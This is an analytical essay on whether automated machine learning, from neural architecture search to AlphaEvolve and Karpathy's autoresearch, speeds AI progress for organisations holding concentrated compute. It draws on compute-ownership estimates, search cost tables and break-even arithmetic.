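# Does automated machine learning speed up AI progress when compute is concentrated?

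## What the question means

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is the use of computation to make design choices that researchers would otherwise make by hand. These include how to clean the data, which family of models to use, how to connect the layers of a neural network, and how to set the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (roughly, how far each training step moves the network). *What is AutoML?*, an introduction by the developers of several AutoML tools, lists these tasks and a few more. The developers want to open machine learning to non-experts and to speed up research on machine learning itself.

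That second aim suggests a conjecture. If computers can search for better designs, an organisation with many computers can use them to find better designs. Those designs get more out of the same computers, so the organisation can search more effectively the next time. As this repeats, the organisations that started with the most computing power move further ahead of everyone else. Most of this is plausible, but each step depends on a quantity (how much computing power the search takes, how much its result saves, how easily others can copy it), and the conjecture includes no estimates of these quantities.

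### How a search works

The best-studied branch of AutoML is neural architecture search, which looks for the structure of a neural network. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides it into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The same division works for the rest of AutoML.

The search space is the set of designs that the search can try. Many searches look for a small motif, called a *cell*, rather than a whole network, and build the network by stacking copies of it. One such space has two kinds of cell, each with five blocks, and every block needs two inputs and an operation to apply to each input. Elsken and colleagues count this as 40 choices. Even with five options per choice (an invented figure), there would be about 10²⁸ designs. That is too many to try, so people use what they already know about good networks to narrow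 the space, at the risk of excluding designs that nobody has thought of.

The search strategy is the rule for choosing which design to try next. The simplest is to pick at random. An evolutionary search keeps a population of scored designs, makes a slightly altered copy of a good one (with an added layer, say), then scores the copy and adds it to the population. Other strategies train a second network to propose designs and reward it when its designs score well.

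Scoring the candidate designs uses most of the compute. The straightforward way to score a design is to train it fully and test it on data it has not seen, which takes one full training run per candidate. Researchers therefore use shortcuts. A common one is the proxy task, a smaller task that stands in for the real one. For example, cells that a search found on CIFAR-10, a small collection of images, reached state-of-the-art results on the much larger ImageNet. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, describes another shortcut, which is to train a candidate briefly and extrapolate its learning curve. Any such shortcut reduces the compute a search needs but adds some risk that the design it picks would not score best in the full test.

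### Counting compute

AI researchers use "compute" to mean an amount of calculation. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training takes so many FLOP that people often count in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Papers also report GPU-days, each of which is one graphics processor running for a day, but these can only be compared between similar chips.

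*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (OpenAI, 2018) estimates the compute used to train ResNet, a well-known image-recognition network. Passing one image through the network takes 11.4 billion paired multiplications and additions, or about 23 billion FLOP. Training takes roughly three times that per image, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the network. Training ResNet on 1.2 million images, with 128 passes through the whole collection, therefore takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.117 petaflop/s-days. An early architecture search that trained 12,800 candidate networks used an estimated 22 petaflop/s-days based on operation counts, or 31 based on processor time. (The method is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three.) By these estimates, the search used about 190 to 265 times as much compute as training ResNet once.

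In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving scores for the results. The environment is usually a simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action. One action together with the simulator's response is an environment step. In self-play, the agent trains on games against copies or earlier versions of itself. With a simulator and self-play, a team can use compute to generate training data as well as to train on it, so it can get more Go games without finding more Go players.

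### Who holds the compute, and where it goes

"Concentration of compute" can mean that a few organisations hold most of the world's AI chips, or that somebody uses a very large amount of compute on a single problem. The first can be true without the second, because a company can own millions of chips and still spread them over cloud customers, advertising systems and hundreds of research projects.

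The best recent figures on who owns AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip stocks from sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around five million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the conversion into H100-equivalents compares peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, so it only approximates how useful a chip is in practice.

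*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using a dataset of about 500 large AI systems. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. But governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so if anything the real shift was larger.

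Each country's share of compute depends on what one counts. Pilz and colleagues locate 75% of computing performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, look at where compute has ended up since 2022 and put 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and cloud capacity they rent abroad.

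Owning chips is also not the same as using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
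| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world's chip makers had sold some 20 million by then, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a guess that about 16 million were running, which would put the five developers' share at a little under 40%. If installation takes longer than that guess assumes and only 12 million were running, their share was about half. These numbers are tentative, but the share seems to be rising. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, while OpenAI's roughly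 quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

So compute is concentrated, but among several developers. The ranges for the top four overlap, and any of them could run a search that another could run. If AutoML does favour large holders, the gap to look for is between this group and everybody else. University researchers can rent chips too, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2022 that leaving state-of-the-art technology to a few centres with huge compute budgets could create oligopolies and shrink the pool of talent.

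Compute spent on one problem has to be measured differently. OpenAI's 2018 analysis tracked the compute used in single training runs, which was then growing about tenfold a year, rather than the size of the biggest data centre. OpenAI chose this measure because a company could not simply use a whole data centre to train one model. Each training step depends on the result of the one before, so past a certain point extra chips help little.

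Architecture search gets around this because thousands of candidates can train independently at the same time. In 2018, OpenAI listed it with huge batch sizes and expert iteration (a program searches for strong moves, then trains a network to imitate them) among the approaches that had "greatly increased these limits, at least for some applications". AutoML therefore connects the two kinds of concentration by giving an organisation with many chips a way to use them on one problem. OpenAI's remark is about how much compute a project can use, not whether the results justify the expense.

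### From better designs to a growing lead

The conjecture is that search uses compute to find better designs, which make later compute more productive, so those with the most compute gain the most.

The middle link has good support. OpenAI calculated in 2020 that training a network to the level of AlexNet, the image recogniser that set off the deep-learning boom, took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same years. So better designs and training methods can contribute more than better chips, at least on a task that gets a lot of attention. Architecture search contributed some of those improvements, but people found most of them, including residual connections, which let a signal skip over layers.

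The first link is weaker, and a figure in the 2018 analysis counts against it. Training the Transformer, the human-designed architecture behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while the early architecture search took roughly 250 to 350 times as much. The comparison is not quite fair because the Transformer figure leaves out any compute its inventors used on failed attempts. Still, people found the most consequential design of the period without a giant amount of compute.

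For the last link there is a simple break-even rule. Suppose a search costs S and finds a design that saves a share s of the cost of training. If one training run costs C and the organisation does N of them, the search pays when

s × C × N > S.

Whether a search is worth paying for depends on how much a laboratory spends on training. A hypothetical search that costs $500,000 and cuts training costs by 1% would save a large laboratory $1 million on a single $100 million run, twice what the search cost. A small laboratory would save $100 on a $10,000 run, so it would need 5,000 such runs to break even.

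The early architecture search gives a sense of real magnitudes. Take S as 22 petaflop/s-days and C as the 0.117 of one ResNet training. A design that saved 10% would pay for itself after about 1,900 runs. (That search was after accuracy rather than savings, and it worked on smaller images, so this is a gauge of scale and not a verdict on it.)

The rule leaves out copying. A small laboratory cannot justify the search, but once somebody publishes the design, it gets the same 1% without searching. N in the formula then becomes the number of runs that *everyone* does, so 5,000 small laboratories with one run each could together justify a search that none of them could justify alone. Vanschoren makes roughly this case for AutoML in *Democratising artificial intelligence to accelerate scientific discovery*. He wants open platforms that record which models work on which problems, so that a team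 with a new problem can start from what others have found, and he expects AutoML to help smaller teams most.

Whether he is right depends partly on whether those who find better designs share them. Pilz and colleagues observe that companies are often less open about their research than universities, and a company has a fairly good reason to keep a design secret if it saves $1 million a run. It also depends on the kind of search. Vanschoren describes a continuum from AutoML systems that are very general but slow to ones that are efficient because people have built their own assumptions into them. The efficient systems suit small teams, while the general ones have a better chance of finding something really new but take the most compute.

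Large holders of compute could gain the most from automated machine learning without progressing faster and faster. The break-even rule covers only one search, and for a lead to compound, each later search must also find a saving. If every round cuts training costs by 10% (again an invented figure), ten rounds bring them down to 35% of their starting level. If the saving instead halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, holders never get costs below about 81%, however many rounds they run. The first search saves 10% in both cases, so its result can't show which pattern will follow.

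The first question is whether AutoML improves as it matures, with searches that need less compute, keep finding savings, and produce results that transfer to other tasks. Game-playing agents should provide the strongest case for AutoML speeding up progress, because compute generates their training data as well as their designs. Their compute and storage requirements also determine who can take part in the research. Fast simulators could reduce or increase the advantage of having more compute. An experiment that used to need a cluster may fit on one processor, which lets small groups run it but also lets an organization with more compute run thousands at once.

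## Neural architecture search: from 800 processors to one

Progress in architecture search is unusually easy to trace because for years most researchers tested their searches on the same small collection of images. Between 2016 and 2019, the compute needed for a search fell by a factor of about 100,000. That drop matters less for the conjecture than whether the designs kept improving, since needing less compute mainly lets more people run searches.

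### The 2016 search, step by step

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le used a small neural network, called the controller, to design larger ones. Both worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

The controller outputs a design as a list of choices. For each layer of an image classifier, it picks the height, width and number of filters (small grids of weights that the layer slides across the image), with four options for each. Each pick feeds into the next, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The controller also picks which earlier layers to connect to each new one. Even ignoring the choice of connections, there are 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible 15-layer networks.

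Next, the system builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, then tests it on 5,000 others. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.92 become rewards of 0.73 and 0.78.

The reward then adjusts the controller's parameters θ:

change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(a₁, …, a_T; θ)

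Here R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier rewards, and P is the probability that the controller gave to the choices a₁ to a_T. If a network's reward is above the average, all its choices become a little more likely, and if it is below, they become less likely. Because the rule doesn't separate the choices that helped from those that didn't, good choices only stand out after they have appeared in many networks. This is one reason the search needed so many.

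Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each with eight networks in training, so they used 800 GPUs at once. They started with six-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 candidates. In all, they trained 12,800 networks, or 16 per GPU.

Zoph and Le did not report how long their search took, so its length is less certain than the usual figure suggests. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), which both later co-wrote, gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. Another paper they co-wrote gives 21 to 28 days, and the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives two weeks. The higher of OpenAI's two estimates of the compute used, 31 petaflop/s-days, assumes 28 days at a third of the chips' peak speed. Two weeks would make it about 16, and OpenAI's other estimate, from counting operations, is 22, so the uncertainty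 does not change the order of magnitude.

The best network got 4.47% of the test images wrong. Adding 40 filters to every layer by hand reduced the error to 3.65%. That was slightly better than one human design, a DenseNet with 3.74%, but worse than a more refined DenseNet with 3.46%. People had also decided in advance where the network would shrink the image, and they tuned the learning rate and other settings after the search.

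The same method did better on text. It found a recurrent cell, a unit that reads text one word at a time, and a model built from that cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The best earlier model had 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The cell also helped somewhat with translation. In Google's translation system, it raised BLEU, the standard translation score, by half a point over the usual cell with the same amount of computation.

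### How the cost fell

Researchers first reduced the compute by searching for a cell instead of a whole network. Zoph and colleagues used 500 GPUs for four days to search for two cells on CIFAR-10, then built their ImageNet networks from those cells. The search took 2,000 GPU-days, an eleventh of what the earlier whole-network search took. Allowing for faster chips, they estimated that their search was about seven times more efficient.

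The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. An unpublished human design was equally accurate but needed 42 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with NASNet's 24 billion. NASNet also improved a standard system for locating objects in pictures, although nobody had run the search on that task.

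AmoebaNet came next, and it wasn't cheaper. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with evolution. From a population of 100 trained networks they drew 25 at random and altered a copy of the best. Each time a new network joined, the oldest dropped out, however good it was, which kept the search from settling too early on one lucky result. Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. (*A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* prints this total as GPU-hours, and the NASNet paper has the same slip in its own totals.)

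The big drop in compute came from weight sharing. The earlier searches trained each candidate from random weights, recorded one score and discarded the weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights in one large network containing every candidate. Where a design might use a 3×3 filter, a 5×5 filter or no filter, the large network holds every option, and a candidate is one route through it. Training a candidate for a step changes the weights along its route, and the next candidate that uses any of the same parts starts from those weights.

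The search alternates between two phases. In the first, it goes once through the training images and updates the shared weights along routes that the controller proposes. In the second, it keeps those weights fixed and trains the controller, scoring each proposal on a small batch of held-out images. It trains only the final architecture from scratch. The search for cells took 11.5 hours on a single gaming GPU.

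The weak point is how the search scores candidates. The shared weights are a compromise between all the candidates, and *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that this keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance. The search therefore ranks candidates by how well they perform with the shared weights, and the ranking may change once each is trained with its own weights.

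DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang presented in 2019, removed the controller. It runs all the possible operations at each point, blends their outputs in adjustable proportions, and improves the proportions by gradient descent, which also trains the weights. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest proportions. Dong and Yang (2019), in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, reduced the computation with GDAS, which samples one operation per connection at each step. Running all eight, as DARTS does, would take about eight times as much time and memory per step.

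Dong and Yang collected most of the compute figures and CIFAR-10 results in the table. Cutout is a training technique that blanks out a random patch of each image.

| Search | Processors and time | GPU-days | Parameters (millions) | Error | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 for 28 days | 22,400 | 37.4 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet | 500 for 4 days | 2,000 | 3.3 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
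| AmoebaNet | 450 for 7 days | 3,150 | 3.1 | – | 3.12% |
| ENAS | 1 for 11.5 hours | 0.45 | 4.6 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 1 for 1 day | 1 | 3.4 | – | 2.82% |
| GDAS | 1 for 4 hours | 0.17 | 2.5 | 3.75% | 2.82% |

From top to bottom, GPU-days fall by a factor of about 130,000. The chips differ, but even if a day on the newest was worth ten days on the oldest, the fall would still exceed 10,000-fold. Error rates hardly change. The one large gain in quality came early, with NASNet, which needed less than a tenth of the parameters of the 2016 network. Later searches took thousands of times fewer GPU-days and found networks of about the same quality. Among networks sized for phones, the best version of AmoebaNet was still 1.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than the best GDAS network, although it was also somewhat larger.

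### Where the saving came from

Searching for cells instead of whole networks, and judging candidates after fewer passes through the data, cut the compute needed by roughly a factor of ten. Weight sharing cut it by a factor of several thousand.

Pham and colleagues used weight sharing on both kinds of search space, which separates its effect from that of a narrower space. The space of whole networks had 1.6 × 10²⁹ designs and took about seven hours to search, while the space of cells had only 1.3 × 10¹¹ and took 11.5 hours. So once candidates shared weights, a narrower space saved no time, but it did improve the result. The cells reached 3.54% error with 4.6 million parameters, while the whole network reached 3.87% with 38 million.

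The proxy task also saved a lot of compute, but the table doesn't show this because all six searches used CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images, and at NASNet's image size, each has about 107 times as many pixels. One pass over ImageNet with the same network would therefore take about 2,500 times as much computation. Dong and Yang ran their low-compute search directly on ImageNet with unchanged settings and got poor results.

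The reported search times also leave out the work that went into designing the search spaces. Zoph and colleagues filled theirs with operations that were already common in human designs. DARTS used a similar space, dropping some operations that had gone unused and adding some that had proved useful, and Dong and Yang adopted it. They then designed one of the two cells by hand, which cut the search from 0.21 to 0.17 GPU-days, or about four hours, and slightly improved the network. Those four hours cover only the last step of a search that others had been working on since 2016.

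This is an example of copying, and it counts against the conjecture. Google used thousands of GPU-days to find which spaces were worth searching, then published the answer. Three years later, two researchers at Sydney and Baidu could start from that answer with one processor. When a search needs so little compute, a large laboratory has hardly any advantage left under the break-even rule.

(The headline costs do flatter the cheap methods a little, since they count one search. Dong and Yang ran four and kept the best cell. When other researchers repeated DARTS on CIFAR-10, with several searches and the training needed to choose between them, they set aside 10 GPU-days.)

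### How much the search adds

A poor search method can still find a good network, because the search space may contain mostly good networks or the training tricks may explain the network's performance. The obvious check is to pick designs at random from the same space and train them the same way.

Early comparisons with random search favoured guided search. Real and colleagues ran evolution, a controller and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run, and random search came last. Zoph and colleagues found that their controller's best network beat the best one from random search by more than a percentage point of accuracy. The gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, and they suggested that a well-built search space makes random search hard to beat.

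The checks got weaker with weight sharing. Pham and colleagues compared their recurrent cell, which had a perplexity of 55.8, with a single random cell, which had a perplexity of 81.2. A search looks at many designs and keeps the best, so comparing its result with one random design is a weak test.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search the same budget as DARTS. They also stopped weaker designs early by training every design briefly, giving the top quarter four times as much training, and repeating the selection. This let them try over 300 random designs on the Penn Treebank in two GPU-days. Then they added weight sharing, still choosing designs at random.

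| Method | Perplexity | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | – |
| ENAS, same design retrained by the DARTS team | 58.6 | – |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| The same with new random seeds | 56.5 | – |
| Best human design | 54.4 | – |

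The last three rows complicate the comparison. Changing only the random seeds moved the result by a full point, more than the difference between DARTS and random search with early stopping. A human design beat all the others, although it used a special output layer that they lacked and that might have helped them too. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping reached 2.85% error, against 2.89% for ENAS, but DARTS did better than both.

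Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019. None came with everything needed to repeat its results exactly. Seven had released at least the code for the final training, but none had released the random seeds.

In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci examined the effect of training tricks. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each method with the average random design from its own search space, trained the same way. Many of the methods struggled to beat that average by a significant margin. In the DARTS space, the training recipe mattered more than the design, and the designs were so close in accuracy that changing the random seed could reorder them. Similarly, in the first table above, cutout alone lowered NASNet's error by 0.76 points, while NASNet and ENAS differed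 by 0.13 points without cutout.

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, then found a clear advantage for searching. They searched for ImageNet classifiers that had to run within a fixed time on a phone, in three spaces of increasing size. Their search, TuNAS, ran five times in each space, and one run cost about as much as training 15 to 30 random designs. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

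| Search space | Designs | Average random design | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Best known design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Like MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

Early stopping alone would probably not have closed the gap between random search and TuNAS. Bender and colleagues trained every random design for 90 passes, without the early stopping that helped random search so much in Li and Talwalkar's experiments. But training 250 random designs used at least eight times as much compute as one TuNAS run, and random search still scored 0.7 to 1.7 points lower.

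I think differences between the search spaces explain both results. In the small, well-studied spaces used for CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, people had already removed most of the bad designs, so a randomly chosen design was nearly as good as one found by search. As Bender and colleagues widened the space, the average random design got worse, from 74.1% to 71.7%, which left more room for search to improve on it. Even their smallest space relied on earlier search, because its layer sizes came from one that used much more compute.

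In that table, going from 20 random designs to 250 took 12.5 times the compute and gained between 0.2 and 0.8 points, so a better method helped more than extra compute. TuNAS beat the best design already known in each space by 0.1 or 0.2 points. With modest compute, it could search a much wider space and recover what others had already found, but it didn't improve on that by much.

### What lasted

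The Transformer is the hardest test, because so much of the world's compute now goes into training its descendants. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le ran an evolutionary search that started from the human-designed Transformer and aimed to improve translation. The resulting model matched the original large Transformer with about 38% fewer parameters, and scored 0.7 BLEU higher at a size suited to phones. In 2021, So and colleagues searched over the basic operations of a language model and found Primer. They traced most of its benefit to two simple changes, squaring the output of one activation function and adding a small convolution to the attention layers. They reported that, at 500 million parameters, Primer matched a standard Transformer with a quarter of the compute.

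Neither design replaced the Transformer, despite the fourfold saving. Savings measured against one baseline at one size often shrink against a better-tuned baseline or at a larger size. The part of Primer still in use is its squared activation, a line of code that anyone can copy. It appears in some later models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4, but Meta's Llama models and many others use a gated activation that people designed.

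The Evolved Transformer also became famous for its energy use because of a mistaken estimate. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated in 2019 that the search had caused about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, some of whom had run the search, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Efficient chips and data centres accounted for a factor of about five. The remaining factor of nearly 19 came from the proxy task, in which the search trained small models, whereas the earlier estimate had assumed full-size ones.

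By 2025 architecture search had become a regular way to fit known designs to particular hardware. Nvidia's Puzzle method, for example, starts from a finished language model, trains more efficient substitutes for its layers, and picks the combination that best fits a given chip's memory and speed. Nvidia used it to cut Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to 49 billion parameters. TuNAS similarly looked for the most accurate model that could run within a set number of milliseconds. Such searches save money every time somebody runs the model, so they are worth most to whoever serves the most users, but the savings don't make the next search any better.

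### Does discovery scale with compute?

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Nan and colleagues, makes the boldest recent claim for architecture search. Its system, ASI-Arch, uses language models to propose new architectures, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. The team used it to search for better forms of linear attention, a substitute for the Transformer's attention mechanism that needs less compute. Over 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours (about 830 GPU-days), it produced 106 designs that the team counted as state of the art. The number of such designs rose steadily with the compute used, which the team called a scaling law for scientific discovery.

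The curve counts successful experiments, and about 6% of the experiments succeeded. Any process that succeeds 6% of the time will produce twice as many successes from twice as many experiments, so the plot will be a straight line. Random changes to a decent starting design would also give a straight line, perhaps with a lower slope. And a hundred designs that each slightly beat an old baseline may all be versions of the same small improvement. To show that discovery scales in the sense that matters for a growing lead, the team would have to plot the quality of the *best* design against compute, and compare it with random changes using the same amount of compute.

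A second problem is that ASI-Arch searched with models of about 20 million parameters and tested its finds at up to a few hundred million, far below the size of leading language models. This again assumes that results on a small proxy task carry over to larger models, and Primer shows that a design can look promising at a modest size and still not be adopted. Until somebody trains one of the 106 designs at a much larger size against a well-tuned rival, ASI-Arch is evidence that compute can produce more candidates, but whether it produces better ones is still open.

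## Language models that rewrite training code

Most architecture searches choose among options that people listed in advance. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), the robotics researcher Alex Irpan argued that this limits them no matter how much compute they have. A person has to write the code that turns a set of choices into a trained model and a score, and the search can vary only what that person thought of. Irpan made the same criticism of OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to solve a Rubik's Cube in simulations with randomly varied conditions. He thought the robot's success depended on the year or so that people had spent finding out which conditions were worth varying.

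Irpan thought that models able to write code might ease the limit. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had just begun to turn plain descriptions into working snippets of code. He wrote that such searches would look more promising if a model could quickly add each newly noticed dimension. In this scenario, a person still notices what is missing, and the model only does the programming. In later systems, the model also decides what to change.

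Searching over programs predates using language models to rewrite training code. In 2020, Real, Liang, So and Le built AutoML-Zero, which evolves whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. In 2023, Chen, Liang and colleagues searched over short programs and found Lion, a rule for updating a network's weights that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. Both projects widened the search beyond architectures, but Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI4AI-Bench* that they did so within a compact search space and on short proxy tasks. A random edit to a program usually breaks it or does nothing useful, so a search that relies on random edits needs a very large number of trials that each take little compute.

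### AlphaEvolve inside Google

AlphaEvolve replaces the random edits with ones that a language model writes. According to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, a user supplies a description of the problem, a working program to start from, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
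2. Google's Gemini models write altered versions. A fast model tries many ideas, and a slower, more capable one makes fewer but better suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The programs and scores go into a database, which supplies the next prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. AmoebaNet worked similarly in 2018, but it drew its changes at random from a short fixed list. A language model can rewrite any part of a program and has learned from a lot of working code. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the system described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) changed a training program's optimizer, initial weights, loss function and hyperparameters over 15 successive edits.

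People no longer have to list the dimensions, but they still have to write the evaluator. In a customer statement that Google Cloud published, Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains said that engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

Google DeepMind reports three gains from AlphaEvolve that bear on its own AI work. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. These are the company's own figures, but Google had used the scheduling rule for over a year before publishing them, and that use is better evidence than a benchmark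 score.

Making the routine 23% faster cut its running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). Since this shortened training by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even eliminating that time would have saved only about 5%. Further searches on the same routine have less and less to gain, so to keep saving 1% a round, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding new parts of the program that people had left inefficient.

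Google has not published the cost of the search, so we can't apply the break-even rule from the first section. Such a search still clearly suits a large company, because a saving of 1% on training runs or 0.7% on computing is worth far more to a large laboratory than to a small one. The 0.7% covers all of Google's computing, not only its AI chips. As an illustration, though, 0.7% of the roughly five million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Google owns would be 35,000, compared with seven of a university's 1,000 processors.

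A search also takes people's time. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimize a routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. If so, savings that were too small to justify an expert's time become worth pursuing, and a company the size of Google has many of them.

None of this amounts to a growing lead by itself. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on, which is the kind of loop the conjecture describes, but only by 1%. The world's AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is about 1% every three days.

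Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, lists wider use of the system but no further cut in Gemini's training time. Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing its next AI chips. The system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (fast, temporary storage), work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, one of Google's databases, writes to storage.

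Some of the largest gains in the update came from outside Google. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. These gains are hard to compare with the 1% because Google DeepMind doesn't report the starting points or the resources used in the searches. The customers' code probably had more room for improvement because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training heavily. If so, the largest developers benefit most from each percentage point of improvement but have the least room to improve further.

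These results spread differently from those of architecture search, where Google published its cells and search spaces and anyone could use them. A way to split a multiplication on Google's chips, or a scheduling rule for Google's mix of jobs, is of little use elsewhere, so the tool spreads instead. Open-source programs such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed AlphaEvolve within months, and any Google cloud customer has been able to buy AlphaEvolve itself since July 2026. Other organisations can run the same kind of search on their own code, but each has to pay for it and can spread the cost over only its own training runs.

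### Autoresearch: five minutes on one GPU

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much smaller system that anyone with one good GPU can run. It gives a language model the script that trains a second, small language model of about 50 million parameters. The first model may change anything in the script, including the architecture, the optimizer and the training loop, but not the separate file that prepares the data. Each changed script trains for exactly five minutes. The system keeps the change if the result beats the best so far, and otherwise goes back to the earlier version and tries something else. That allows about 12 trials an hour, or nearly 300 a day.

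The score is the number of bits per byte that the trained model needs to encode text it has not seen. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so lower is better. Each trial runs for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of training steps, so a change can improve the score by making the model learn more from each step or by making each step faster. Every trial is also a proxy task, because a change that helps in the first five minutes may not help over several hours.

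Karpathy reported that the system tried about 700 changes to his training code and kept about 20. These cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours (11%), even though he had already tuned the code himself.

If each of the 700 trials took the usual five minutes on one GPU, the search used about 58 GPU-hours, not counting the language model. Karpathy times the full training on a machine with eight GPUs, so saving 0.22 hours per run saves about 1.8 GPU-hours. Under the break-even rule, the improved code would save as much compute as the search used after about 33 full training runs. The early architecture search would need an estimated 1,900 runs, even with a generous 10% saving. Karpathy also published the improved code, so other people's training runs can count toward the 33.

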